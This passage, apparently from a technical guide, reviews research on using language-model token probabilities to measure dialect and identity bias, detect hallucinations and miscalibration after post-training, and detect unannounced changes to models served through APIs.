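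Barnhart and colleagues also trained the models themselves, using three methods that learn from human preferences, and the pattern for dialect hardly changed. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the three, Llama 3's trait associations rose by an average of 0.175, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Nearly every trait moved by about the same amount, so their order stayed almost the same. Because the rise applied to "brilliant" as much as to "lazy", it doesn't mean the stereotype got stronger.

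The same reasoning applies to Meta's post-trained version, Llama 3 Instruct. Its trend was flatter than the base model's, but most traits were now more likely after SAE than after AAE. Barnhart and colleagues read this as a new bias. It could also mean that the model is less likely to continue an AAE tweet with any adjective on the list. Comparing the adjectives' combined probability after AAE and SAE would show whether this is the case. Hofmann and colleagues' measure of stereotype strength is safer because it subtracts the average for the other adjectives, which removes any shift that all the adjectives share.

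*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon et al., 2026) asked three post-trained models to rate tweets rather than complete a sentence. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini scored the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they rated each tweet separately, all three gave the SAE versions higher scores for positive traits and lower ones for negative traits. The difference was moderate for articulation, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, and below 0.2 for determination.

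The differences generally grew when the model was given both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. This matters when choosing a test, because a system that ranks job applicants compares them with each other. But the effect was weaker in some other Llama models. Some of the traits also describe the text as much as its author. A model may rate a tweet with non-standard spelling as less sophisticated because the tweet is informal, but a lower rating for intelligence is harder to explain that way.

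The log probabilities showed differences that did not appear in the ratings. Llama 3.1 8B could give two versions of a tweet the same intelligence score but assign different probabilities to that score. Low scores on positive traits were generally more likely for AAE, although a few results showed the opposite. For example, a score of 3 for stupidity was about three times as likely for the SAE version. As with "Cats" and "Dogs", this ratio should be reported with the probabilities themselves.

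Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often increased the bias, particularly when two tweets appeared side by side. They present this as the opposite of Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models were more positive when race was explicit. But the tests differ, since the first names a dialect and the second a race. Training may have taught models to be careful with the word "Black" but not with "AAVE", the abbreviation used in the prompts.

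*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) gives two likely reasons the bias persists. Filters remove AAE from training data so often that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections. Reward models, which score replies during post-training, are about 4% less accurate on AAE text and often score the SAE version higher. Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias by training Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the score it had originally given the SAE version. This reduced the difference for about half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but had mixed effects when the model compared them.

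### When two measures disagree

If token probabilities measure a general bias in a model, another test of the same stereotypes should give similar results. Felkner, Lim and May checked this in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (2025), using stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people reported in a survey. One test compared the log probabilities of sentence pairs, as CrowS-Pairs does. The other used textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

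For example, the model judges whether "They are overly sensitive" follows from "They are transgender", and then whether it follows from "They are cis". Neither identity implies anything about sensitivity, so the right answer is always "neutral". The main entailment score is the share of cases in which the model rates the stereotype as more likely to follow from the minority identity than from the majority one. As with token probability, 50% is ideal.

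Felkner and colleagues tested nine models before and after two attempts to remove bias, one using news articles about the community and the other using tweets by its members. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Token probability: original | After news | After tweets | Entailment: original | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base Uncased | 74.5% | 45.7% | 41.1% | 62.5% | 51.3% | 51.4% |
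| BERT Large Cased | 70.7% | 58.5% | 56.9% | 63.2% | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| RoBERTa Base | 69.2% | 64.3% | 54.3% | 73.5% | 77.2% | 77.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 55.8% | 44.3% | 38.7% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 72.4% |

After training on tweets, RoBERTa Base looked nearly unbiased when measured by token probabilities alone, but its entailment score got worse. Across the BERT and RoBERTa models, token probability explained less than a third of the variation in any version of the entailment score (R² ≤ 0.328).

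Felkner and colleagues don't treat entailment as the better test, although judging what follows from a statement is closer to what people use models for. They tried eight ways of turning the entailment probabilities into a bias score, and only 5 of the 28 possible pairs of scores had an R² above 0.5. Two of those five pairs used nearly identical formulas. Because the entailment score depends so much on the choice of formula, it can't serve as the standard for judging another measure.

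The wording of the sentences also affected both measures. Entailment scores depended heavily on particular stereotypes, such as those about being "deviant". Token probability scores depended more on the word for the majority group, and "cis" produced many of the most extreme differences, probably because it was rare in the training data. Leaving the group word out of the sum doesn't remove this effect, since the word still changes the predictions for the rest of the sentence. (The paper's abstract says that entailment is more sensitive to this wording, but its detailed analysis found the opposite.)

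The disagreement may also come from extra training. After trying to remove the bias, the researchers had to train each model on about 400,000 entailment examples before they could use it for that test, which may have brought some of the bias back. The two columns for each model would then describe somewhat different versions of it. All nine models are also small and old, with at most 1.6 billion parameters, so the figure of 0.328 may not hold for current ones. Even so, a good score on one measure isn't enough to call a model unbiased.

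### Asking models for their opinions

Researchers measure political bias by giving a model survey questions and reading the probabilities of the answer letters. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They treated a 70% probability for A and 30% for B as if 70% of a population had chosen A and 30% had chosen B, then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

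"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" found that the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback leaned liberal.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) challenged this method in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave about 40 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found that the order and labels of the answer options explained much of the apparent pattern in the responses. When they randomised the order, the models' answers moved towards an even split between the options, regardless of model size.

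Suppose a model favors the first answer, A, by 0.7 in logits and favors "agree" over "disagree" by only 0.1. If "agree" comes first, its logit is 0.8 higher than that of "disagree" and its probability is 69%. If "agree" comes second, its logit is 0.6 lower and its probability is 35%. Averaging the two logit differences leaves 0.1, or a probability of 52%. A researcher who used only the first order would report a clear political opinion, although almost all of the 0.8 difference comes from the model's bias toward A.

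If a model gives every answer the same probability, its answers can still look like an opinion. When 55% of one group and 80% of another agree with a statement, such a model will seem to represent the first group better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained many of the apparent similarities between models and demographic groups.

The problem persists in newer work, including the 2026 *CogBias* tests, which showed a strong preference for the first option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models answered a popular political test differently when they didn't have to pick an option, and that rewording the questions also changed their answers. Another weakness of first-token scores is that the highest-scoring letter often differs from the answer in the model's written reply.

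To support a claim about a model's politics, researchers need to vary the wording of the questions and the order of the answer options, compare the results with an even split between the options, and count refusals. If an opinion disappears when the model writes freely, it is a product of the questionnaire and doesn't describe the replies that users see.

### Comparing many continuations at once

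Minimal pairs test only the words the researcher thought of. An alternative is to have the model finish a sentence hundreds of times for each group and compare the completions. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents TreeTracer, a visual tool for doing this.

The user starts with a prompt such as "She decided to work as" and chooses a word to replace, for example with a list of male names. TreeTracer generates many continuations, groups those with the same grammatical structure, and uses a second language model to sort the words into categories. It then draws a branching diagram for each group. The width and position of the branches show where the two sets of continuations separate.

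A rare word may never appear in a sample of the model's outputs, which can make a difference between groups look absolute when it isn't. TreeTracer therefore takes a word from one group's diagram and calculates its probability after the other group's prompts, even if it never appeared there. The user can then tell whether a word missing from the sample for women is very unlikely after those prompts or was only missed by chance.

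When a word consists of several tokens, TreeTracer's diagram shows the geometric mean of their probabilities, to avoid penalising long words. If the two tokens of "bakery" have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the probability of the word is 0.09, but the diagram shows 0.30. These figures can help compare the same word between groups, but they aren't probabilities of whole words and won't add up to 1. The second language model may also introduce its own biases into the word lists, which is why users can edit them.

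Pelossi and colleagues tried the tool on GPT-2 XL and on Apertus, a newer family of open models. A preliminary user study suggested that it makes comparisons easier. The tool is best for finding differences to investigate, because someone who searches hundreds of branches will find some large ones by chance. The next step is to test any interesting difference with new prompts.

Diffusion language models allow a method that needs less computation, because their first step estimates probabilities for every blank position at once. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself" over all positions, which gives the expected number of female pronouns in a story. It does the same for male pronouns, then compares the female share of the expected pronouns with the female share in finished stories. If the two shares differ, the procedure that fills in the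 blanks may be adding its own bias.

This takes one run of the model, whereas generating 120 stories in 96 steps each takes 11,520. Stories about one gender may use more pronouns, so pronoun counts can't stand in for character counts. The paper therefore estimates the share of female protagonists with a separate measure, based on the first likely pronoun.

### From a probability gap to harm

A difference in probability changes a decision only if the decision was close. Suppose a model chooses between two job candidates, A and B, and A is better qualified. A's logit might be 3 higher than B's when A is white, but only 1 higher when A is Black. The model picks A both times, so a test based only on its choices finds no bias. If a misleading comment in the file then adds 2 to B's logit, A still wins in the first case but loses in the second.

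*FairStress*, a test that the research institute Ai2 released in October 2026, checks written decisions for this kind of hidden difference. It has 300 scenarios, each with two candidates, in areas such as hiring, lending and healthcare. The researchers turn these into more than 13 million test cases by varying the candidates' identities and adding arguments for changing the decision. One argument is that a senior leader has privately recommended Candidate B, and in a matching version the leader has recommended Candidate A.

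Ai2 tested open models along with Claude and GPT models. When the prompts contained no demographic information, the models treated the two versions of a scenario almost equally. As the candidates' identities became more explicit, the same argument changed the models' decisions more often for some groups than for others, even when the models' first choices looked fair.

FairStress counts changed decisions instead of reading logits, so it works on models that don't return log probabilities, but it doesn't prove that smaller margins caused the differences. It defines fairness as treating everyone identically, and Ai2 notes that someone who wants to correct for past discrimination might use another standard.

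A researcher with log probabilities can estimate how much a gap matters. The dialect stereotype in GPT-3.5 has a strength of 0.19. Adding that to a logit difference raises a probability of 50% to about 55%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.2%. The gap might therefore change very few decisions in a system that approves nearly all applicants, but it could change many in a system that picks the best of many similar applicants.

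A probability gap alone supports only the claim that the model associates a trait with a group in the prompts tested. A claim about harm needs evidence from the system people use, with its real instructions, documents and decision rule. Developers can take 500 real cases, change only the name, dialect or other sign of group membership, and count how many decisions change beyond the number that change when they repeat the same request. If none do, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%, which could still mean up to 600 people a year in a system that handles 100,000 applications annually.

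## Using token scores to locate errors in generated text

A developer can use token scores to decide which parts of a reply to check first. The check is still necessary because a low probability doesn't prove that a token is wrong, and some false statements have probabilities close to 1.

### Tracing one answer

Suppose someone asks a model who designed a certain lighthouse and when, and the model answers, "Brandvik designed it in 1894." The table gives invented scores for each token. The runner-up is the most likely token that the model didn't write.

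| Token | Log probability | Probability | Entropy (bits) | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | −0.87 | 0.42 | 2.4 | The (0.38) |
| vik | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.3 | t (0.02) |
| designed | −0.51 | 0.60 | 1.6 | built (0.31) |
| it | −0.07 | 0.93 | 0.4 | the (0.06) |
| in | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.2 | around (0.01) |
| 189 | −0.06 | 0.94 | 0.4 | 190 (0.04) |
| 4 | −0.78 | 0.46 | 1.8 | 7 (0.41) |

1. Mark every position where the entropy is above 1 bit. Here that means "Brand", "designed" and "4".
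2. At each marked position, replace the token with the runner-up and let the model continue from there.
3. Compare what the new reply claims with what the original claimed.

Starting with "The" leads to "The designer was Brandvik, in 1894", which rewords the same answer. "Brandvik built it in 1894" is nearly the same. Replacing "4" with "7" changes the date to 1897, and the model gave "4" only 1.1 times the probability of "7", so the date is the claim to check. The average log probability of the reply is −0.33, a typical token probability of 0.72, which doesn't show where the problem is.

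In the name "Brandvik", a high score for the token "vik" shows only that "vik" is likely after "Brand". The score would be just as high if Brandvik were the wrong person, so the first token of a name is usually more useful for finding errors. Even the first token of a correct name can score low if the name is rare, because dozens of more common names share the remaining probability. One strong alternative name is a better sign of uncertainty about the fact than many weak ones.

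*LogitScope* (Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca, 2026) presents an open-source tool that produces such traces. The tool also reports varentropy, the variance of −log p across the possible next tokens. Varentropy is high when one token has the highest probability and hundreds of unlikely ones share the rest, but it is zero when two tokens split the probability evenly. Ahmed and colleagues are therefore not quite right to interpret high entropy with high varentropy as a sign that the model's probability is divided between distinct options.

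They also write that such regions often coincide with invented facts, but they don't measure how often. In their test, which used a very small model, reversing the word order of the opening of the US Declaration of Independence raised average entropy from 1.70 to 6.33. This shows that the measure responds to scrambled text, which is much easier to detect than a wrong date in a fluent sentence.

### Separating doubt about wording from doubt about facts

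Forcing runner-ups one at a time is slow, and some interfaces don't allow it. The alternative is to ask the same question several times and group the replies by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two replies in the same group if each implies the other, and used a second language model to judge this. Semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups:

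H = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of all replies with meaning c. If ten replies name Brandvik in ten different wordings, the entropy over exact texts is 3.3 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero. If five of the replies give the date as 1894, four as 1897 and one as 1901, the semantic entropy of the date is 1.4 bits. A researcher without access to probabilities can estimate p(c) by counting replies, as in these examples, and Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well.

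The method looks for confabulations, which are wrong answers that change for no good reason from one attempt to the next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which an open model was asked for a person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten replies per question. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, which means it ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. Entropy over exact texts averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.698.

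The grouping can also go wrong. When several replies dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and another only to 1998, the method treated them as different answers and raised a false alarm. Long replies need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of the answers.

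Later results are less encouraging. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, report an AUROC of 0.78 for semantic entropy on base models but only 0.51 on post-trained ones. They collected wrong answers to which post-trained models had assigned a probability of at least 0.95, then asked each question ten more times. In 68.4% of cases the model kept repeating the same false answer, so semantic entropy could not detect the error.

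Huang and colleagues' figure of 0.51 probably doesn't apply to post-trained models in general. Farquhar and colleagues' models were all post-trained too, and scored between 0.78 and 0.81 in every family. The 0.51 comes from a passage about errors that models make with near certainty, where entropy varies little.

In a long reply, entropy is more useful for finding the first error in a run than the errors that follow it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tracked Qwen3 models as they wrote long factual answers. Entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim, then lost half of that rise within one token because the text that followed was fluent and consistent with the mistake. Among models of up to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another than on those that began a run. The follow-on claims were almost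 four times as common (10,900 against 2,858).

Errors also made further errors more likely. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and in the 8-billion-parameter model, 1.71 times as likely. A reader who finds an error at an entropy spike should therefore also check the sentences after it, even if their scores indicate high confidence.

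### Do the probabilities match how often the model is right?

A cut-off such as 0.95 is useful only if answers above it are usually right. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of answers with a probability of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, a researcher sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The figures below are an invented example with 1,000 answers.

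| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 100 | 40% | 38% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 200 | 65% | 57% | 8 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 300 | 90% | 78% | 12 | 3.6 |
| Above 0.95 | 400 | 98% | 83% | 15 | 6.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 71.8% | | 11.4 |

The total in the table's last column, 11.4 percentage points, is the expected calibration error (ECE). A filter that sent every answer at or below 0.95 to a person would catch 214 of the 282 errors and miss 68, and the person would also have to read 386 correct answers.

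Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the same was true of GPT-4 before post-training, but that its calibration was worse afterwards.

Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured calibration on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model with and without its chat template and calculated the ECE over the probabilities of all four options.

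| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no template | ECE, post-trained, with template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
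| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. It raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average, and the chat template added another 2.7. In each family, the larger post-trained model was better calibrated than the smaller one but worse than its base model.

For all six post-trained models, confidence stated as a percentage had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the probability the model assigned to the word "true" when asked whether an answer was correct. That probability was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. Moving the answer to the user's turn before asking is a simple correction that lowered the ECE by 9.8 points on average.

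Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions with free-text answers. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were wrong.

| Model | Base: confident answers | Base: share wrong | Post-trained: confident answers | Post-trained: share wrong |
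|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,746 | 3.2% | 5,326 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2,831 | 3.7% | 8,788 | 23.5% |

A 0.95 cut-off that is safe for a base model can let through one error in every four answers after post-training. Huang and colleagues' headline figure, a 10- to 35-fold increase in confident errors after post-training, is less reliable. For Qwen3 8B, the factor is 35 in the main comparison but 10 in a separate test of chat templates.

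They also attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their counts don't clearly support this. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 after post-training with the chat template, and 108 after post-training without it. Removing the template eliminated about 85% of the increase for Llama, about half for Mistral 7B, and about two thirds for Qwen3 8B. This may be because chatty replies contain many predictable words, which raise the geometric mean without making the fact any more certain. Scoring only the tokens that state the fact would avoid this problem.

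### Why base models are calibrated and post-trained models often aren't

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for good calibration in base models. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Slightly lowering the probability of its most likely answer on those questions would improve its next-token predictions, which is what base training rewards. Training should produce such an easy improvement, as long as the model can estimate how its answers will be distributed before it starts to write one.

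In more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. A model's confidence on a question was the share of its 50 sampled answers that fell into the largest group with the same meaning.

Many post-trained models were overconfident, and their calibration depended on the type of training. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version trained only to imitate example replies was fairly well calibrated. Adding DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, made calibration much worse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that training Qwen3 4B Instruct to imitate correct answers, some of which it had written itself, restored the calibration that reinforcement learning had degraded.

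The formula for DPO helps to explain the overconfidence. For each pair of replies, training minimises

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

where m measures how much training has raised the log probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The loss is 0.127 when m is 2, 0.018 when m is 4 and 0.0003 when m is 8. It never reaches zero, so further training keeps widening the gap, even when the model has no good grounds for preferring one reply. Huang and colleagues put a limit on m that depends on the model's entropy. On Mistral 7B, this produced up to 35.3% fewer near-certain errors than ordinary DPO.

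Incentives add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in post-training give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are right.

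### When one answer takes nearly all the probability

Post-training can also concentrate probability on one reply when many would be equally good. Calibration doesn't apply in such cases because there is no correct answer. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) reports this pattern in the output probabilities of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked an open question, such as whether bugs are real, the model gave almost the same noncommittal reply every time, while the base model's replies varied widely.

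janus's post first attributed the model's narrow output to reinforcement learning from human feedback. janus corrected the post after learning that OpenAI hadn't used reinforcement learning on this model, but had trained it to imitate examples, including model outputs that people had rated highly. Imitation alone can therefore narrow a model's output. Huang and colleagues' measurements on successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this, since entropy fell during imitation training. Preference training then widened the gaps between logits.

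A simple test is to ask for a random digit and read the scores. An even split over ten digits has an entropy of 3.3 bits. If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally, the entropy is 0.8 bits. Such low entropy is a fault for a developer who needs varied output, such as for training data.

### Finding the step where reasoning went wrong

In a reasoning model, the useful scores are usually in the chain of thought rather than the final answer. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that most tokens in a chain of thought are predicted with near certainty, and that a minority with high entropy, such as "however" or "suppose", determine the direction of the reasoning. During reinforcement learning, they updated Qwen3 32B using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The model scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics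 competition, and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 AIME than it did when trained on all tokens.

That result concerns which tokens to train on. It suggests where to cut a chain of thought when looking for a mistake, but doesn't show that mistakes happen at those tokens. A developer can have the model continue ten times from just before a high-entropy token and ten times from just after it. If eight of the first ten continuations reach the right answer and only two of the second ten do, choosing that token probably made the reasoning go wrong. Whether the written reasoning caused the answer is a separate question.

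Token confidence can also help to choose between whole chains of thought. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models solve each problem many times, discarded the chains with the least confident stretches, and chose the answer by a vote over the rest. They scored stretches because averaging over thousands of tokens hides a short burst of uncertainty. With 512 chains per problem, GPT-OSS-120B reached 99.9% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 97.0% for an ordinary vote, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. The larger benefit is reduced computation, since a version that stops weak chains early generated up to 84.7% fewer tokens.

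Vote shares can also be miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models using a chain of thought on school arithmetic were underconfident, in that their most common answer was almost always right but often won by a small margin. A narrow vote is therefore weaker evidence of an error when a model reasons first than when it answers directly.

### Long texts and AI agents

A single cut-off also works badly across a long text, because log probabilities tend to rise as the text goes on. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found this rise over the whole reply and within each sentence, as earlier words narrow down what can follow. A probability of 0.6 may be normal for the first word of a sentence but unusually low for the tenth. The fairest comparison is with tokens at similar positions in other replies to the same kind of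 prompt.

Shi and colleagues also tested how well log probability separates good answers from bad ones. Raising the minimum log probability towards −2.5 quickly improved the separation, but raising it further helped little, and above −1 the filter began to reject many correct answers. Low scores thus identify very bad text more reliably than high scores identify the best text.

Log probabilities averaged over long runs can show which kinds of task are hard for a model. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, recorded the log probabilities of GPT-OSS-120B while it worked as an agent on scientific tasks. The mean was about −0.27 per token (a typical token probability of 0.76) in tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra or planning how to make it. It was −0.22 or higher (a typical probability of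 at least 0.80) in tasks with a set procedure, such as running a simulation.

In a procedural task, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to beat its usual success rate, but in the more uncertain tasks it needed nearly the whole run. However, the difference in log probability between the two kinds of task is small, and procedural work may involve more predictable text, such as commands and file names. An average over every run also can't show which step failed, so a developer needs the trace of the failed run to find it.

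### Glitch tokens

A token in the prompt sometimes causes strange output. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before training the model, and the vocabulary can include tokens that hardly appear in the training text. The model then learns almost nothing about these tokens, which researchers call glitch tokens, and including one in a prompt can disrupt the reply.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", and it output "Distribute". When they prompted it for information about "TheNitrome", it began to describe curry. Adding a space ("The Nitrome") produced a sensible answer about a game studio, because the tokenizer split the text into different tokens.

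A developer working with an open-weights model can search for glitch tokens by asking the model to repeat each token in its vocabulary and reading the probability it assigns to that token at the start of the copy. An ordinary token should score close to 1, and a token that scores near zero in several differently worded requests is suspect. Such a token in the prompt can cause unusually low scores throughout a reply, so it makes sense to check the prompt before examining the reply. A fault in the serving software can produce similar scores.

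### Errors that leave no trace in the scores

Confident falsehoods are the most serious errors to miss. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) includes a model's answers to the question "What is a third divided by a half?" The right answer is two thirds. The model took "a third" to mean 3, divided it by 0.5 and got 6. It made the same mistake in the repeated samples, so the semantic entropy was zero.

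Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all such errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different instructions and a different worked example. The models got 4% to 14% of them wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and accurate.

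Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The cut-off for "high" was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so it was sometimes well below 0.95. Post-training again raised the certainty of errors. In Mistral 7B, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version and at least 0.9 in the post-trained version.

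Low entropy can't distinguish between facts, confident inventions and refusals. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to say "I don't know" does so with low entropy. As models learn to decline more questions, a monitor that treats low entropy as a sign of a correct answer will count those refusals as correct answers. The paper also found that the entropy signal reversed on questions about citations, which have to be looked up.

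A stronger model's scores can reveal some errors that a model's own scores miss. If a model gives "1894" a probability of 0.95 and a stronger one gives it 0.02 after the same text, their log probabilities differ by 3.9, even though the first model's entropy is low. Chakrabarti used such gaps to adjust six models during generation, making a token less likely when its gap was far from the average. After the adjustment began, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the reply fell by 35% to 74%. The method needs a stronger model that can score the same tokens, and it misses mistakes both models make.

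Token scores cannot flag what a reply leaves out. In 68% of the runs examined in the study of scientific agents, the agent obtained a result and then ignored it. One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting the list. Finding that error requires comparing the agent's conclusion with the evidence it had collected.

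## Comparing scores to find what changed in a model or its deployment

A company can change a model's weights, number format or serving software without changing the model's name, and users may notice only that the replies seem worse. Comparing token scores for the same prompt on two dates can show whether something changed, and comparing scores between two versions of a model can help identify the change.

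Scores for identical requests vary, mainly because of other users' traffic, so a single difference is weak evidence that the model or its deployment changed. Suppose the log probability of "yes" averages −1.20 over ten requests on Monday and −1.35 over ten on Friday. If individual scores normally have a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.022, and the drop of 0.15 is almost seven times that. If the standard deviation is 0.30, the standard error is 0.134 and the same drop could easily be chance.

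### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues built a monitor on this comparison. It sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output and records the log probabilities of the top candidates. To compare two periods, it averages each token's log probability within each period and calculates

S = (1/n) Σ_i |average_i(before) − average_i(after)|

where n is the number of different tokens on the lists. A permutation test then checks S against the noise. The software pools the requests from both periods, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates S, many times over. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003 and something has probably changed.

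The single-letter prompt "x" can reveal changes to a model even though most of them have nothing to do with that letter, because training usually alters all of the model's weights and so affects its scores on unrelated text. Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only about 1% better.

To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered versions of each model tested. They fine-tuned some versions (trained them further on a small set of examples) for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. In the others, they added random noise to the weights or removed some of the weights. The table shows results for five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. AUC, the AUROC score used earlier for semantic entropy, here measures how well each method distinguishes altered versions from the original.

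| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of one sample an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

At GPT-4.1's prices, tracking log probabilities costs about a thousandth as much as the cheaper of the other two methods. It also had a higher overall AUC than the algebra questions, but this lead is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. It was clearly better at finding small changes, reliably detecting the removal of 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions needed about 6% and the reply comparison 50%.

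Comparing log probabilities also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was much less reliable at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a few small added matrices. On a small Qwen model, one step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. With that many tests, a p-value cut-off of 0.05 would produce about 227 false alarms a day, so they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7, so the live monitor would probably have missed a single fine-tuning step.

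It still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, where users might expect a provider to keep serving the published weights. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests an update to the tokenizer. The causes of most of the others are unknown. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

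### Near-tied prompts

Many of the strongest models don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that needs only the first token of each reply. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for the highest score.

Suppose two tokens have equal logits and the temperature is 0.01. Each appears half the time. If an update raises one logit by 0.05, dividing by the temperature makes the gap 5, which gives odds of 148 to 1, and the other token almost disappears. If one token had been ahead by 1 before the update, it would have appeared virtually every time both before and after, and the change would not have shown in the sampled output.

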